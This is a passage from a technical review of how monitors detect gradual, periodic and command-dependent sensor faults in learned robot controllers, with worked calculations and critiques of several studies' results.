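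| Drift per step (standard deviations) | Delay (steps) | Size of the shift at the alarm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 20 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | about 94 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | about 435 | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | about 2,020 | 0.2 |

A drift ten times as slow takes only about 4.6 times as long to detect, and the shift is smaller when the alarm comes. Any steady drift is detectable in theory, however slow, but in practice the errors also wander in normal operation, and a detection rule responds the same way to a slow drift as to wandering of the same size.

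*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* also reports lower accuracy on gradual faults. When the machine's movements became larger over 200 to 400 steps instead of all at once, PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.73 on the lander, from 0.95 to 0.89 on Acrobot and from 0.73 to 0.67 on Breakout. A CUSUM of the raw readings did no better than chance on the lander (0.50) and worse than chance on Acrobot (0.43), although *OOD-RL-Bench* describes gradual drift as well suited to CUSUM. The readings vary widely in normal flight, so a slow change is hard to see without first subtracting the predicted readings.

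### Detector settings, robots and model size

Hong fitted a formula for the boundary *ε**, the drift rate at which detection becomes likely:

log *ε** = *a* + *α* log *z* + *β* log *W*

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations needed for an alarm, *W* is the length of the detector's window, and *a*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. Within a single robot, detector settings explained 89–97% of the variation in the boundary. Prediction across robots was much worse, explaining 45% of the variation. An engineer can therefore estimate how a new setting will move the boundary on one robot, but can't apply the result to another.

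Hong attributes the difference to how strongly each robot's prediction errors respond to drift. A short calculation shows how much this can vary. Let *b*ₜ be the offset in one reading, and let *F* be the change in the predicted next reading when the current one changes by one unit. The drift then adds approximately this much to the error in that reading:

*b*ₜ₊₁ − *F* *b*ₜ

For a position sensor, *F* is about 1 because the prediction moves with the displaced reading it starts from. The offsets in the prediction and the next reading almost cancel, so the error includes only the offset's growth during one step, perhaps 0.0003 metres. For a velocity that friction halves at every step, *F* is 0.5, and an offset of 0.2 causes an error of about 0.1.

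The boundary existed and had the same shape regardless of model size, and average error in normal operation was a poor predictor of its location. This is probably because the detectors compare a model's errors with that model's normal range. Suppose a small model's error is normally 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a drift adds 0.4. If a larger model halves all three numbers, the drift still raises the error by two standard deviations. Greater accuracy would help only if it reduced the normal variation by a larger proportion than the error added by the drift.

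*Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) gives a similar example from a real aircraft. One of two redundant sensors broke shortly before 2,500 seconds. A Kalman filter's estimate often disagreed with both sensors before and after the failure, but the variance of its errors rose significantly only after the failure. An inaccurate model can therefore still be good for monitoring if its errors are steady.

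Hong advises engineers to measure how prediction errors respond to drift before relying on a monitor. They can do this by adding offsets of known size to recordings of normal operation. The recordings won't show how the policy would react to the false readings, so some tests should run on the machine or in a simulator.

### False alarms on Walker2d

On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the detectors raised an alarm in 12% to 44% of episodes at the weakest drift, 0.0001 per step. Hong treated this as the false-positive rate and corrected the detection rates at stronger drifts:

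corrected rate = (raw rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

Correcting for false alarms lowers a raw detection rate of 60% to 55% if the false-positive rate is 12%, and to 29% if it is 44%. The correction assumes that false alarms are equally likely with and without drift. It may also remove a few real detections, since even the weakest drift reached 0.07 by the end of the episode.

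After the correction, the boundary was about 0.002 per step at every setting of the z-score detector. More sensitive settings had appeared to detect slower drifts on Walker2d, but the extra alarms were mostly false. An uncorrected detection curve can hide this, which is a good reason to plot the drift-free alarm rate beside it.

### A robot that falls before the alarm

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, fell at nearly all the drift rates. At 0.05 per step, it fell within about 25 steps, when the offset had reached 1.25. The detectors needed about 50 steps to respond, so none raised an alarm. They detected the drift only at higher rates, where the error grew fast enough to trigger an alarm before Hopper fell.

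If a robot falls before the detector raises an alarm, the episode looks like a missed detection in a table of results, although the errors may have been rising clearly when it ended. An engineer can distinguish such episodes from other misses by recording the time from the onset of the shift to the fall as well as the detection delay. A higher detection rate at later deadlines does not help if the robot usually falls before them.

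Hong concludes that no internal monitor can respond in time to some drifts, but his experiments support this only for the detectors he tried. With independent errors, the best rule in the table above could reach a threshold of 13.7 within 25 steps if the drift moved the mean error by at least 0.073 standard deviations per step. At that minimum rate, lowering the threshold to 6.9 would shorten the delay only to 20 steps, and it would cut the guaranteed average run length from a day to 100 seconds at 10 readings a second. Either alarm would come too late for a robot that falls after 15 steps.

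Hong recommends external monitoring for such robots. For example, a separate tilt sensor could trigger a recovery movement when the robot tilts past a fixed angle, without waiting for evidence of a shift. An engineer could also train the policy with random sensor offsets so that it stays upright for longer. That training may also make the prediction error grow more slowly, so the engineer would have to measure the detection delay again.

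### Whether a monitor can detect periodic drift

Hong also tested an offset that rises and falls as a sine wave. None of the detectors found it, and he concludes that prediction errors contain no usable information about drift that oscillates evenly around zero. He warns that an attacker could exploit this.

The argument is correct for the average of signed errors. If four successive errors are 0, 2, 0 and −2, their average is zero, but the average of their squares is 2. In general, a sine wave of amplitude *A* has a mean square of *A*²/2, so a detector based on squared error should respond if the amplitude is large enough.

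Hong's main evidence is a comparison of the errors' power, which measures how strongly they fluctuate. On HalfCheetah, linear drift raised the power to about 200 times its baseline value, while periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. Both drifts had a setting of 0.01, but this was the growth per step for linear drift, whose offset reached 7, and the amplitude for periodic drift, whose offset never exceeded 0.01. The mean square of the linear offset was about 330,000 times as large as that of the periodic offset, so the comparison can't show whether the shape of the drift mattered.

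Hong also reports no detections of sine-wave drift, even at an amplitude of 0.5, which is harder to explain because the weakest linear drift that a detector found reached only 0.21. A sine wave of that amplitude exceeds 0.21 in magnitude for about 72% of each cycle, and its mean square is more than eight times that of the linear drift.

The calculation for position sensors doesn't resolve the contradiction. It suggests that the error may depend on how much the offset changes from one step to the next, but even if one cycle took all 700 steps, the sine wave would change by up to 0.0045 per step, 15 times as fast as the linear drift. Smoothing doesn't fully explain the contradiction either, because the variance and percentile detectors used none. The two results may come from different robots or detector settings, or the experiment may contain an error. Hong plans to release the code when the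 paper is published. The natural next step would be to repeat the experiment with linear and periodic offsets of equal mean square.

A small periodic drift is hard to detect. If it moves the mean error up and down by 0.3 standard deviations, the mean squared error rises by only 4.5%. A CUSUM designed for an increase in variance would need roughly 28,000 steps to reach a threshold of 13.7, while a rule given the cycle's period and timing would need about 610. An engineer who expects a particular cycle, such as a sensor warming and cooling as a heater switches on and off, should therefore test for that cycle directly.

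### A baseline that absorbs the drift

Many monitors update their baseline during operation so that harmless changes don't cause false alarms. A common method moves the baseline a small fraction *λ* of the way towards each new error. If the error drifts by *g* per step, the gap between error and baseline grows until the baseline moves just as fast:

gap = *g* / *λ*

If the error grows by 0.001 standard deviations per step and *λ* is 0.01, the gap never exceeds 0.1 standard deviations. After 10,000 steps the error is ten standard deviations above its original level, but a monitor that tracks only the gap still detects nothing unusual.

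A Kalman filter can absorb a drift in the same way, because its corrections carry part of a faulty sensor's drift into the next prediction. In navigation systems that combine a satellite receiver with inertial sensors, the usual chi-square test on the residuals finds abrupt faults promptly but works poorly on gradual ones, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Influence of Satellite Configuration and Fault Duration Time on the Performance*.

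Averaging helps because the gap, though small, always has the same sign. *Fault Detection and Exclusion for Tightly Coupled GNSS/INS System* describes a method called AIME, which applies the chi-square test to the mean error over a sliding window and gives less weight to noisier errors. AIME detects steadily growing faults better than tests on single steps. If the baseline is updated, a simpler remedy is to store the original baseline and raise an alarm when the current one has moved too far from it. This works because the baseline moves by *λ* times the gap at every step, so its total movement is *λ* times the sum of all the gaps.

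Some filters are designed to correct for drift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests that if a sensor seems to have a constant bias, the filter can estimate the bias as an additional variable and correct for it. Like any continuous correction, this can hide a sensor's ongoing deterioration, so the estimated bias should have its own alarm limit.

A redundant sensor provides a check that needs neither predictions nor a baseline. Suppose a robot has two velocity sensors, each with noise of 0.05 metres per second, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If one sensor drifts by 0.0001 metres per second at each step, the difference reaches 0.3, more than four standard deviations, after 3,000 steps, or one minute at 50 steps a second. Averaging the differences would reveal the drift much sooner.

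As on the cart, the difference doesn't show which sensor is at fault, and the two may drift together if both warm up. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) also averages each sensor's own errors over time to identify the drifting one, and relies on the redundant sensors to recover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends keeping a health score for every sensor. The controller uses the healthiest one, but the others keep running so they can still reveal faults and take over if needed.

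Zhang and colleagues point out that extra sensors cost money. A cheaper alternative in navigation is solution separation, which compares the main filter's estimate with those of smaller filters that each leave out some of the measurements. If one measurement is drifting, the estimate from the filter that omits it will gradually diverge from the others. Running several filters takes more computation, and excluding a faulty measurement can make later detection harder. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of a lasting fault close to the smallest detectable size, detection became less reliable the longer the fault continued, because the filter was running without the excluded measurement.

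### Faults that the policy does not trigger

Suppose a quadcopter's motor works normally up to 70% of full power but can no longer go beyond it. The craft hovers at 50%, and the policy rarely commands more. All the predictions are correct until the craft has to climb quickly to avoid an obstacle, so the first large error comes when the craft most needs full power.

A fault that appears only occasionally is also hard to detect by accumulating errors. Suppose it shifts the error by one standard deviation, but only at the 20% of steps with a certain command. In a CUSUM designed for this shift, those steps add 0.5 on average and the other 80% subtract 0.5. The sum therefore falls by an average of 0.3 per step and keeps returning to zero. A separate sum that counts only the steps with that command rises by an average of 0.5 each time, so it reaches an alarm threshold of 13.7 after about 27 such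 steps, or 137 steps in all. The same sum takes about 27,000 steps, or 45 minutes at 10 readings a second, if the policy gives the command once in 1,000 steps, and it doesn't rise at all if the policy never gives the command.

Benchmarks contain few faults of this kind. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag and colleagues excluded a fault linked to one command if its triggering condition was met at fewer than 20% or more than 80% of normal steps for any of five policies. This ruled out the fault on the lander and Ant. On Acrobot, no detector had an AUROC above 0.65. On Breakout, PEDM reached 0.60 and ACTI 0.89, but a version of ACTI that didn't receive the commands did just as well. None of these tests covers a command that the policy gives only rarely, such as once an hour.

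Scheduled test manoeuvres can find such faults. Before each flight, the quadcopter could run every motor at full power for three seconds while clamped to the ground, and a force sensor could check that the thrust exceeds a fixed minimum. This check doesn't depend on the learned model, which may have been trained on little full-power data. Its detection delay depends on the schedule. If the test runs once an hour and a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, the mean delay is half an hour. Some manoeuvres are too risky to perform routinely. For these, the engineer has to prevent the policy from relying on them or accept that a fault may first appear in use.

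### Unfamiliar states with correct predictions

A learned model sometimes predicts well in places where the policy has never been trained. Suppose a delivery robot that normally works in a hall drives through an open door into the yard. Its wheels respond as before, so a command to move 0.1 metres forward still moves it 0.1 metres. The prediction error stays near zero even though the policy has never learned to avoid cars.

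A familiarity score can detect this by comparing the current state with normal data instead of with a prediction. If the robot's position along the hall normally has a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 5, a position of 45 metres is seven standard deviations away. Mittag and colleagues built such a score, called occupancy, to detect states that are outside the policy's usual range but still have predictable transitions. It measures how far each state-command pair is from the normal mean, adjusting for how the variables usually vary and correlate.

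The score did poorly in their tests, ranking tenth of fifteen detectors by AUROC (0.86). Its mean delay was 60 steps, compared with 11 for ACTI. Combining it with ACTI lengthened ACTI's delay by almost five steps without raising the AUROC. However, all four faults in the main comparison can disturb the transitions, so the comparison didn't isolate the case the researchers designed the score for.

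Distance from a single mean can also mislead. If a robot arm always works half a metre to the left or right of centre, the mean lies in the centre, where the arm never works. An arm stuck there would get a very low score. Measuring distance to the nearest normal examples avoids this problem but requires more storage and computation. Either score can also cause false alarms when the machine visits a rare but harmless state.

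Checking whether each reading looks normal can't replace prediction error either, because readings that arrive several steps late are still ordinary readings. On the lander, the state's distance from its normal mean had an AUROC of 0.50 for this fault, compared with 0.73 for PEDM. On Breakout, PEDM reached only 0.54, while the best detector reached 0.72. If the sensors timestamp every reading and their clocks agree with the controller's, comparing the timestamps with the controller's clock reveals the delay directly.
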